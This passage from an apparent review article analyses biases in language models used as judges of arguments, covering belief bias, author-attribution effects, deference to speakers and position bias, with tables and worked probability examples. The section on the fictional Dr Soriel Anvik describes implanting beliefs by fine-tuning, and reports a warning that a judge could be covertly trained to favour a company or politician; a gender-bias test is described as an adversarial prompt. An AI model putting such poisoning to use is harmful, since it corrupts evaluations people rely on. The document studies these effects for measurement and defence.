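When judges overrate a bare assertion, they usually acknowledge that it lacks evidence. Zahraei and colleagues read the explanations that eight models gave when they scored bare assertions at 5 or more. In 88% of these cases, the explanation acknowledged that evidence was missing. In another 11%, it appealed vaguely to experts or a scientific consensus. In the remaining 1%, it cited specific studies or institutions that did not appear in the sentence.

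For example, one model gave a 6 to the claim that you cannot tell people's sexual orientation from how they look or act. Its explanation described the claim as a "generally accepted truth", even though it "lacks supporting evidence or elaboration". If this is typical, training a judge to spot missing evidence would do little good, because it already can.

The 88% is a share of the failures the researchers selected, not of all verdicts, so it doesn't measure how often judges fail. A written explanation also may not reveal what produced the score, since a model could arrive at a 6 for some other reason and then write a plausible justification. The explanations do show that a judge can write a correct criticism without visibly lowering the score.

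### How the gap grows during training

Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Zahraei and colleagues tested three of these versions to look for where in training the bias arises.

The first model had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. The next stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and receives a reward when a program confirms its answer is right.

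The gap on misinformation with the first prompt was 2.44 points after supervised fine-tuning, 3.29 after DPO and 3.14 after RLVR. The other three prompts show much the same pattern.

| Stage just completed | Gap on harmful claims, across four prompts | Gap on misinformation, across four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.76–1.99 | 2.40–2.44 |
| DPO | 2.34–2.44 | 3.07–3.41 |
| RLVR | 2.38–2.48 | 2.97–3.42 |

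Training amplified the bias. DPO widened the gap on misinformation by about a third, and the last stage left it roughly unchanged. This may have happened because the preferred answers in the training pairs usually reject misinformation. The model could then learn to respond to such claims with disapproval, which would carry over to its ratings. But with the first prompt, the gap was already 78% of its final size after supervised fine-tuning. How much of that came from the model's original training on general text is unknown, because the comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning.

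Part of the increase might come from the model using more of the scale, rather than from a stronger preference. If a model scores a claim 3 and its negation 5, and further training doubles every score's distance from the midpoint of 4, the scores become 2 and 6. The gap doubles, but the model separates the two sentences no more reliably than before. Comparing the gap with the overall spread of the model's scores would show whether this happened.

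The bias persists through all three stages, and Zahraei and colleagues conclude from this that the training data is more to blame than the training method. That doesn't follow, because the data and the method changed together each time. Running DPO again with different pairs, or using the same pairs with a different method, would separate their effects.

An audit of two sets of safety-training examples, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, provides better evidence about data. WildGuardMix contains 157 examples that teach a model to reject claims of white superiority and none about claims of black superiority. A model trained on these examples could learn to associate one group's name with offensive text instead of learning a rule about claims of superiority.

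### Should the truth of a claim count?

A judge may be right to give true claims higher scores. In Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy, a cogent argument needs premises worth believing. On this view, if the visitor numbers in the supported library argument were invented, a judge with that information should give the argument a lower score, however well the numbers supported the conclusion.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about people in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*. They note that an effect of prior belief on perceived argument quality is "not necessarily a sign of irrationality", and cite a Bayesian model by Hahn and Oaksford in which prior beliefs should affect how good an argument seems.

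A simple calculation shows one way this can be reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks that a writer is 80% likely to be reliable. A reliable writer's evidence always points to the truth, while an unreliable writer's is equally likely to point either way. The writer presents evidence for a claim. If the reader already thought the claim 90% likely, the probability that the writer is reliable rises to

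0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.88.

If the reader had thought the claim only 10% likely, it falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10), or 0.44. The reader has good reason to trust the same kind of evidence less when it supports an implausible claim.

But this only justifies doubting the premises an argument contains. It can't justify a high score for a sentence that has none. In Bayesian terms, reading an argument changes the odds of its conclusion like this:

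odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio says how much more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. A bare assertion offers no evidence, so its ratio is about 1. If a judge thought the conclusion 98% likely before reading, it should think so afterwards. Now take an argument for the opposite conclusion, which the judge thought 2% likely, and suppose its evidence has a ratio of 10. The odds rise from 0.02 to 0.2, and the probability from 2% to about 17%.

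A judge that reports how likely the conclusion is after reading will rank the bare assertion far higher, 98% to 17%, but reporting how much support the argument supplied reverses the ranking. LLM judges with belief bias seem to report the likelihood of the conclusion when asked how well the argument supports it.

Zahraei and colleagues asked about persuasiveness, though, which could mean how readily readers would accept the claim. A 6 might then be a fair prediction, since most people accept that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19. But the human raters who read the sentence gave it a 1, and the judges' scores still differed when the prompt ruled out agreement as a criterion. Even if a judge treats truth as part of quality, a researcher who asks for a score on rhetoric alone needs one that leaves truth out.

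Differences in truth don't explain some of the gaps either. Gemma-2-9B gave a 7 to "Black people should be allowed to own property" and a 1 to the same sentence about white people, and its explanation for the 1 was that the sentence perpetuates racism. The two claims are equally acceptable and neither has a supporting reason, so no theory of good argument can justify those scores. This is a single pair from one model.

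### Implanting beliefs about a fictional person

A model's beliefs about real claims are usually true. To separate belief from truth, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts. They trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents that praised Anvik and another on 836 that criticised him, and compared the models' ratings before and after training.

Training on documents that praised Soriel Anvik raised the score of "Soriel Anvik is smart" from 1 to 6 and cut the score of a strong argument against him from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect, raising "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7 and cutting "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" from 7 to 1. Because the effect reversed with the documents, the training had not simply made the model give higher or lower scores overall. A preference for cautious denials can't explain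 the effect either, since the favoured sentences included plain assertions.

The experiment shows that a judge's scores can follow claims in its training documents whether or not they are true. We therefore can't defend belief bias on the grounds that an LLM's beliefs are usually correct, because false beliefs would affect its scores in the same way. Zahraei and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by training a judge on documents that praise a company or a politician. Arguments favouring that company or politician would then score higher, and ordinary tests of the model's abilities wouldn't reveal why.

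This doesn't settle whether a judge should use its beliefs. A model that has read a thousand documents praising Anvik has some reason, from its own perspective, to accept that he is smart, and a defender of the acceptability criterion could say that it should. That defence again fails for a bare assertion, which gives no reason for its claim.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gap for real claims comes from belief. Safety training may teach a model to condemn dangerous text as well as to disbelieve it, and the explanation given for the low bleach score was that the claim was both dangerous and unfounded. Claims about Anvik's intelligence aren't dangerous, so his case tests the effect of belief alone and doesn't measure the effect of danger.

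The size of the effect is also uncertain. The shifts of five and six points are the largest examples, while the published averages for different kinds of text are about 1.0 to 1.7 points. Before training, the model rated "smart" 1 and "compassionate" 7, although it knew nothing about Anvik in either case. Ratings that erratic will produce some large changes by chance, so picking out the largest can overstate the effect. The training was also unusually intensive, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and 500 through the critical ones, so belief bias from ordinary fine-tuning could be weaker.

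### When the writer disagrees with the argument

The judge's beliefs are easy to confuse with those of the argument's writer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the writer's beliefs in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, five times each. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other, sometimes for the side they favoured and sometimes against it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winner.

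All four debaters did better when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments that one model had written for both sides of a question, it tended to prefer the one that went against that model's belief. It rated these arguments clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence.

Carro and colleagues (2025) call the result paradoxical. They suggest an analogy with human liars, who often tell longer and more elaborate stories, but doubt how far it applies to AI. There may be no paradox, because one judge decided which side won a debate and the other decided which argument was clearer, and the answers can differ. A judge's own view of the issue can affect the first decision more than the second. Models that learn from similar data tend to hold similar views, so a debater who argued for its own view was probably often arguing for the judge's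 view as well.

The stability of the verdicts gives some support for this. Across repeated debates on the same question, with different debaters and arguments, Haiku chose the same side about 85% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. It could also mean that one side of many of these dilemmas is easier to defend, in which case even a judge with no opinion would keep choosing that side.

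The preference for mismatched arguments therefore doesn't contradict Zahraei and colleagues' results. It might even suggest that belief bias affects answers about clarity and relevance less than answers about who won. If GPT-5-chat shared the debaters' views, it was choosing arguments against its own side. But nobody measured GPT-5-chat's views, and Carro and colleagues leave its possible bias as an open question. A direct test would first have to record the judge's own position on each issue.

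### Openness to opposing arguments

A judge with strong views might still change them when it reads a good argument. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested this in *MILLSTONE* with 107 disputed issues, such as whether towns should remove historic statues, from a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They asked models to choose a side, first without arguments and then with different mixtures of human-written ones. Five models answered on all the issues, and four more answered on the ten most divisive.

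In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side in at least 95% of its answers before reading any arguments. Reading arguments often changed a model's starting position. Claude 3.5 Haiku was initially evenly split on removing statues, but it favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it.

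Triedman and Shmatikov summarise this in an open-mindedness score. For each issue it is

100 × Σ w × |p − p₀| / 9,

where p₀ is the share of "pro" answers without arguments and p the share with a given mixture. Only mixtures that reverse the majority answer count. The weight w is 1 when all the arguments favour one side, 2 when three out of four do, and 3 when the two sides have equal numbers. If a model goes from 67% "pro" to 14% after reading three arguments against and one in favour, that mixture adds 2 × 0.53, or 1.06, to the sum.

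On the full set, scores ranged from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but 100 is not a realistic target. A model could always say "pro" at first, switch completely to "con" when most of the arguments are against, and split evenly when the two sides have equal numbers. It would follow the balance of arguments perfectly but score only (1 + 2) / 9, or 33. To reach 100, it would also have to switch to "con" after reading only arguments in favour. The score is therefore useful for comparing models but not for deciding whether one is open-minded.

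Some individual results look more like the effect of a strong prior. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, it took the critical side every time. When it read one argument in favour and three against, it took the critical side only 6.7% of the time. A judge that weighed the arguments equally would not respond like this. A plausible explanation is that the model already favoured the law, and one supporting argument was enough to return it to that view.

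Choosing a position is a different task from rating an argument, and a model could be flexible in one and biased in the other. Other tests of belief change also give less favourable results than *MILLSTONE*. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, as when a bird that we assumed could fly turns out to be a penguin. It found a significant tendency to stick with the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning.

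Being open to persuasion also doesn't help a judge if the wrong arguments persuade it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on questions with known answers about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Without any implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall is just short of statistical significance, but if it is real, the debates led Claude Sonnet 4 to abandon more right answers than wrong ones.

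The title overstates the contrast between people and GPT-5.2. Debate reduced GPT-5.2's error rate from 15.2% to 9.6%, a cut of more than a third, and people's from 58.7% to 42.4%, a cut of just over a quarter. GPT-5.2 made far fewer mistakes to begin with, so it had less room to improve. However, Carro and colleagues (2026) found no comparable gains for LLM judges in most of their other settings, which included giving a model a false belief at the start.

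### Belief bias in people

People's beliefs also affect how they judge arguments. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) asked people how much they believed political claims, such as "abortion should be legal", and then had them rate arguments for or against those claims. People rated good arguments above bad ones, but the largest effect of belief exceeded the largest effect of quality.

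In one comparison, which resembles the essay test for LLMs, the researchers arranged essentially the same sentences into two arguments with opposite conclusions for each topic. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, a news report on the study, that left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics.

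In a repeat of the experiment, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues asked 112 people to rate from 1 to 6 how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Each extra point of belief in the conclusion, on a seven-point scale, added 0.20 points to the rating. Someone who thought the conclusion extremely true therefore rated the argument 1.2 points (6 × 0.20) higher than someone who thought it extremely false. Good arguments scored only 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones, which mixed evidence for and against their own conclusion.

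That comparison depends on the arguments chosen. It compares the most extreme difference in belief with only a moderate difference in quality, since an inconsistent argument still contains some good evidence. Quality might have mattered more if the inconsistent arguments had been replaced with bare assertions. People may have been able to give both bleach sentences a 1 because neither contained any evidence for them to interpret in light of their beliefs.

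Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political experiments with ten models. The original studies had tried to motivate people either to be accurate or to reach a preferred conclusion, for instance by stressing party loyalty. The models' opinions did not shift across these conditions the way people's had.

In two of the experiments, people and models also rated how strong the arguments were. People's average opinions and average ratings were closely correlated across conditions, with Kendall's taus of 0.79 and 0.90. For the models, tau ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. Pate and colleagues see these lower correlations as a sign that the models are less consistent than people. But opinions and ratings can correlate because strong arguments persuade, as they should, or because people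 overrate arguments for what they already think. A weaker correlation could therefore mean that a model ignores good arguments or that it separates quality from agreement better than people do, and the correlations alone don't show which.

The main practical difference between human and LLM judges is that people disagree with each other. In the experiment with 112 people, someone who firmly accepted a conclusion rated the argument about 0.6 points higher than a neutral reader would, and someone who firmly rejected it rated it about 0.6 points lower. On a panel with equal numbers of both, the two effects roughly cancel. Repeated runs of one LLM judge usually share the same leaning, so averaging them doesn't reduce the bias. Adding other models may not help much on some issues. On 21 of the 107 issues in *MILLSTONE*, all five models that answered the full set overwhelmingly took the same side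 before reading any arguments.

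## Who is said to have made the argument

The name attached to an argument can also change a judge's verdict. Researchers measure this effect by changing only the stated author and comparing the scores. For instance, they could attribute the supported library argument to the head librarian, to a taxpayers' group or to no one.

### Ten stated authors for the same text

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models each write 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates and the war in Ukraine. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large, all from late 2024 or early 2025. Each model then rated all 4,800 statements under ten conditions. The prompt either gave no author or attributed the statement to "a person", a person from the US, France or China,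 an unspecified LLM, or one of the four models. The rating, from 0 to 1, measured how far the judge agreed with the statement, not how well argued it was.

When the prompt gave no author, average ratings were above 0.9 for every combination of writer and judge. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models' views are much closer than their reputations as "woke" or "pro-Chinese" suggest. The task may explain part of this agreement, because each writer had to state what it thought was the right position, and moderate answers are easy to agree with. The averages were also so high that naming an author could do little to raise them, so the experiment is better at detecting penalties than bonuses.

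All four models agreed less with the same statements when told that the author was a person from China. DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 0.06 across all topics. On international politics, its ratings fell by 0.24, Grok 2's by 0.14, Mistral's by 0.05 and o3-mini's by 0.03. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

Some individual scores fell to 0 when the author's nationality was given. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to hold that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 gave a statement supporting universal, publicly funded healthcare 0.95 from "a person" and 0 from "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't match the American system.

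In these cases the judge's scores seem to have reflected how well the statement fitted its author, instead of whether the judge agreed with the statement. Germani and Spitale prefer this explanation to hostility towards Chinese people, and the differences between topics partly support it. The Chinese label made no visible difference on environmental topics and slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement with statements about the war in Gaza, whereas general hostility should lower scores on every topic. A direct test would need statements on both sides of an issue, so that each author is credited with some statements that fit and some that don't.

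### A source effect that depends on the text

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports two studies of whether a model's rating of an argument depends on who is said to have made it. The first was an exploratory audit of 26 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o about policy arguments. In one conversation, Claude rated an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on government borrowing. The score was 0.65 out of 1 both when no author was named and when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscally conservative former finance minister. It fell to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken, co-leader of the Social Democrats, and Claude explained that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual stance.

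In another conversation, the score of an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Lindner. Claude treated the unexpected position as a sign that the economic case must be strong, whereas the earlier mismatch between author and argument had lowered the score.

The audit is weak evidence by itself. The attributions usually followed one another in a single conversation, so each score could depend on the earlier ones, and in eight conversations the score never changed. Loi therefore ran a second study, with a plan registered in advance and a separate request for each rating. It collected 2,976 ratings of six texts from five chat models and one specialised evaluator.

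The clearest result comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It rated two opposing arguments about US AI policy, one based on national security and the other on civil rights. The stated author was either CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, or College Republicans, a student group.

| GPT-6 Sol | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
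| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

Compare this with an invented judge that simply likes College Republicans more.

| Judge with a constant preference | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.20 |

The invented judge thinks the civil-rights argument is better and also adds 0.20 for the Republican name, but it adds the same amount to both texts. We can write each of its scores as q + c, where q depends only on the text and c only on the source. When we subtract one source's score from the other's, q cancels, so the difference is the same for every text. The interaction is the amount by which the two differences differ:

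interaction = (difference on text 1) − (difference on text 2).

The difference is −0.20 − (−0.20) = 0 for the invented judge and −0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301 for GPT-6 Sol. A constant preference for one source, even combined with a difference in quality between the texts, cannot produce −0.301.

A constant preference could still look uneven if the judge compressed high scores near the top of the scale. One way to allow for this is to treat the scores like probabilities and suppose that the preference multiplies the odds. On the national-security argument, the odds rise from 0.56 (0.359/0.641) to 1.77 (0.639/0.361), a factor of about 3.2. The same factor would raise the civil-rights argument's score from 0.74 under CODEPINK to 0.90 under College Republicans. Its actual score there was 0.72, so this kind of compression doesn't explain the result.

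Because every text in the second study had a named source, we can't tell whether GPT-6 Sol marked CODEPINK down or College Republicans up. We also can't be sure that the fit between source and argument explains the results. Loi tested one pair of German organisations on the same side of the borrowing debate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still treated them differently depending on the text. The organisations differ in familiarity and reputation as well as in their expected positions.

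Newer models were at least as sensitive to the stated source as older ones. Interactions above 0.05 appeared in both the German and the Swiss comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, but in neither for GPT-4o. In contrast, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, found that changing who was said to hold a moral view affected GPT-4o's judgements far more than those of five newer models. How much the stated source affects a model's judgements seems to depend on the task as well as on the model's age.

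### Human and AI authors

A label that identifies the author only as a person or an AI does not suggest a political position. In Germani and Spitale's data, such labels had tiny effects. Naming an LLM as the author changed average agreement by less than 0.01 in every model.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested whether labels of this kind affect how people and models judge reasoning. They showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation or an appeal to tradition. Each person saw either no label or the same label on every comment: written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI assistance, or by AI with human assistance. The participants, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all rated the logical accuracy of each comment from 1 to 5.

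| Judge | Comments without a fallacy | Comments with a fallacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | about 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People, "written by human" | about 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The 3.84 is the average over all five groups of people, since the label made little difference to how they rated sound comments. But people who believed that a human had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, were much more forgiving of fallacies. The models' figures in the table are averages over all labels, and their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels after correction for the number of comparisons.

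Nahar and colleagues conclude that source-label bias in judging fallacies is mainly a human weakness. Their data support this for the labels they used, but a model that ignores labels may still judge poorly. People who saw no label separated the fallacies from the sound comments by a wider margin than any of the models did. The researchers also chose politically neutral topics and gave no information about the author except whether it was a human or an AI, so the models had no basis for finding a comment out of character. Their result is therefore compatible with Loi's.

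### A female or male speaker

In *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication*, Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh (2025) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 score 2,184 arguments for strength, specificity, persuasiveness and objectivity. Managers at Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had made the arguments when answering questions about company results. The models then scored every argument twice more, once with a prompt that described the speaker as a female company representative and once with a prompt that described the speaker as male. Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh report varying degrees of gender bias in the three models.

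The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of gender, because the new prompts also contained a prejudiced sentence. The researchers had also picked the wording that produced the most biased answers in a pilot. They describe the experiment as an adversarial attack, and it is better evidence about whether someone can make a judge biased than about how the judge treats women in normal use.

Another problem is that mean absolute error measures the average size of the change in score but ignores its direction. If the female label lowered every score by 0.3 and the male label raised every score by 0.3, both would have an error of 0.3, and the largest gap possible with errors of that size would look like equal treatment. Changing only the word "female" or "male" and reporting the signed difference would avoid both problems.

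### Judging a claim and judging its speaker

An attribution can matter even when the judge knows nothing about the speaker. In *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) presented the same claims in two formats. In one, the judge read a question and a proposed answer and decided whether the statement was correct. In the other, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 answered, and the judge decided whether Speaker 2 was correct. One answer was to "just block and ignore" someone who had published a friend's private details. GPT-4o-mini rejected this advice when it was presented as a statement but accepted it when it came from Speaker 2.

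Overall accuracy can hide this kind of shift. Suppose a judge is right about 60% of true statements and 80% of false ones, and then about 75% of correct speakers and 65% of incorrect ones. Its average accuracy is 70% both times, although it has become much more agreeable. Rabbani and colleagues measure this with a deference score:

DDS = (change in accuracy on correct claims) − (change in accuracy on incorrect claims).

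Here the score is 15 − (−15) = 30. Lower accuracy on incorrect claims means the judge accepted more of them, so the score is the rise in acceptance of correct claims plus the rise in acceptance of incorrect ones. Half the score is the average rise in acceptance, in this case 15 percentage points.

Across ten sets of questions, the score was 33.8 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 29.5 for Gemma-3-12B, 9.0 for GPT-4o-mini and −1.1 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score was near zero because large effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Its scores on individual sets ranged from −53 on graduate-level science to +58 on social conflicts. It was far harsher on speakers than on statements in one of these fields and far more lenient in the other.

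The social conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. All four models had their highest scores there, and Gemma reached 87. The correct answers in this set are doubtful. Rabbani and colleagues assumed that if the forum's top reply cleared the person who posted, the other party must have been overreacting, although sometimes neither is. This doesn't affect the deference score, which adds up the rise in acceptance of both opposing claims and so stays the same if we swap which one counts as correct.

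Rabbani and colleagues found that telling the judge whether the speaker was a human or an LLM shifted the score by 17.7 points, more than any other label they tried. Such labels had small effects in the fallacy study, but Rabbani and colleagues used older and mostly smaller models, and their judge had to say whether someone was right instead of rating a comment's logic. They suggest that models treat disagreeing with a human as worse than disagreeing with an AI. If so, asking which speaker argued better may be riskier than asking which argument is better, but nobody has run this comparison on argument quality.

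### Endorsements by people of rising expertise

Deferring to a speaker is not always a mistake. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by a line such as "A Professor thinks the answer is B". The endorsement included no reasons, and the endorser had one of four levels of expertise. The table shows the accuracy of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on one set of medical questions, which was 54.3% without an endorsement.

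| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The model followed the physician almost regardless of the question. It was also more confident in its wrong answers after a physician had endorsed them. Most other models also tended to follow higher-ranked endorsers more. Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias and consider it a safety risk.

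Whether it is a bias depends on how often physicians are right. If a physician is right with probability p, the model's expected accuracy after an endorsement is

0.924 × p + 0.187 × (1 − p).

This exceeds 54.3% whenever p is above 0.48. If physicians got 90% of such questions right, the model would reach 85% by deferring to them, far better than it does alone. The calculation is rough, because real physicians make their mistakes mostly on hard questions, where the model may also be weaker. But it shows that there is good reason for a model this unreliable to defer. The experiment has physicians endorse wrong answers as often as right ones, which makes deference look worse than it is.

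Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are as susceptible as others. However, they took each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave the options, without letting it write out its reasoning first, so their results don't show how a reasoning model would answer after working through the question.

### When the source should count

According to one view, the quality of an argument does not depend on its author. The bare assertion about the library gives no reason for Sunday opening, no matter who makes it, and a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. If a judge gives identical texts different quality scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong.

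The opposing view is that a claim's source is evidence of how much to trust it. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how four professionals, including a lawyer and an immunologist, built arguments from documents. They distinguished the role a piece of evidence played in an argument from its standing, which depended partly on the authority and credibility of its source. A lawyer, for example, has to distinguish an eyewitness account from a rumour.

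In Loi's audit, Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed both views in different conversations, without giving a rule for choosing between them. It wrote at the end of one conversation that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it, and at the end of another, in which its scores had varied by 0.40, that considering the source is important.

Loi's own rule depends on whether the judge can check the claim. A judge can inspect a proof or an inference, so the source adds nothing. It must treat a claim it can't check as testimony, so the speaker's knowledge and motives matter. Many arguments contain both kinds of claim. In the supported library argument, the judge can see that low Sunday attendance is a reason to stay closed but not whether anyone counted the visitors properly, so figures from the head librarian deserve more trust than figures from a passer-by.

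A source's interests can matter as much as its expertise. Suppose a library's budget office, which wants to save money, would report low Sunday attendance with probability 0.9 if attendance was low and 0.45 if it wasn't. The office is then twice as likely to make the report if it is true as if it is false. A campaign for Sunday opening would be reluctant to report low attendance. It might do so with probability 0.3 if the report was true and 0.02 if it was false, which makes the report 15 times as likely if true. A reader who began with even odds should end up 67% sure after hearing from the budget office and 94% sure after hearing from the campaign.

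On this reasoning, an argument from an unexpected source should sometimes gain credibility, yet the judges in the most striking cases above marked it down. Loi adds that the source must really have made the statement and must have lost something by doing so. An out-of-character argument may also indicate that the label is false. GPT-6 Sol flagged CODEPINK's authorship of the national-security argument as doubtful, correctly, since the experimenter had invented the attribution. But a false label doesn't make the reasoning worse. Loi therefore wants judges to assess separately how good the reasoning and evidence are, how credible the source is on the subject, and whether the attribution is plausible.

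This separation fits Wachsmuth and colleagues' dimensions well. The author's name shouldn't affect local sufficiency, but it can count towards the local acceptability of premises that the judge can't check. Their credibility dimension is about the author by definition. A single score for "strength" mixes all of these, so a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak inference or a distrusted author.

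The separate assessments are part of what Loi calls an epistemic constitution, a set of explicit and contestable norms for how AI systems weigh evidence and sources. Loi rejects a blanket rule of ignoring sources because it would discard useful information, and doubts that anyone could list in advance every case where a source matters. One safeguard requires expectations about a source to rest on its record and public commitments, not on stereotypes. The label "a person from China" doesn't meet this requirement, since a nationality is not a public commitment and gives no good reason to expect a particular view on Taiwan.

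The main practical objection is that such norms are hard to enforce. A developer can test whether a judge ignores the source by swapping the names and seeing whether the scores change. No comparably simple test shows whether a judge has given a source the right amount of weight, and Loi leaves turning the norms into auditable standards to future work. Removing the author's name is therefore the safer choice for rating the quality of reasoning, although a text can still reveal its author through phrases such as "as a nurse". But the judge needs to know the source to assess premises that no one can check from the text. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's news release on Germani and Spitale's study, suggests running each question both with and without the source. A gap between the two scores shows that the source affected the verdict, but deciding whether it should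 have requires knowing which premises the judge had to take on trust.

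## Order, length, wording and faulty reasoning

The stated author can change a verdict without changing the argument. So can the order of the arguments, their length and the names the prompt gives to the two sides. Conversely, faulty reasoning should lower an argument's score but sometimes doesn't.

### The swap test

Position bias means favouring an argument because of its place in the prompt. Researchers test for it by having a judge compare the same two arguments twice, once in each order. For the library arguments, this test can give four results.

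| Choice when the supported argument comes first | Choice when the bare assertion comes first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supported argument | Supported argument | Consistent |
| Bare assertion | Bare assertion | Consistent |
| Supported argument | Bare assertion | First position both times |
| Bare assertion | Supported argument | Second position both times |

The flip rate is the share of pairs that end in one of the last two rows. A high flip rate doesn't prove position bias, because a judge that answers partly at random also flips. Let p be the probability that the judge chooses the supported argument when it comes first, and q the probability when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge picks the first position both times with probability p(1 − q) and the second both times with probability (1 − p)q. The flip rate is the sum of these, and the difference between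 them is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q,

which is the effect of position alone. A judge with p = q = 0.8 has no lean but still flips 32% of the time, half in each direction. A judge with p = 0.98 and q = 0.68 flips 33% of the time, almost always towards the first position. Averaging over both orders cancels the second judge's lean, but the first judge needs more runs.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) provides real examples of both from legal decisions. It had models decide difficult appeals after reading an argument for each side, then decide again with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The table splits the flips by direction, calculated from the published flip rate and the share of cases that the first party won.

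| Judge | Flip rate | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 21.6% | 1.7% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 27.2% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 30.2% | 27.6% |

Haiku and Mistral leaned steadily towards the second party. GPT-5-nano had no clear lean, but its verdicts were about as unstable as coin tosses.

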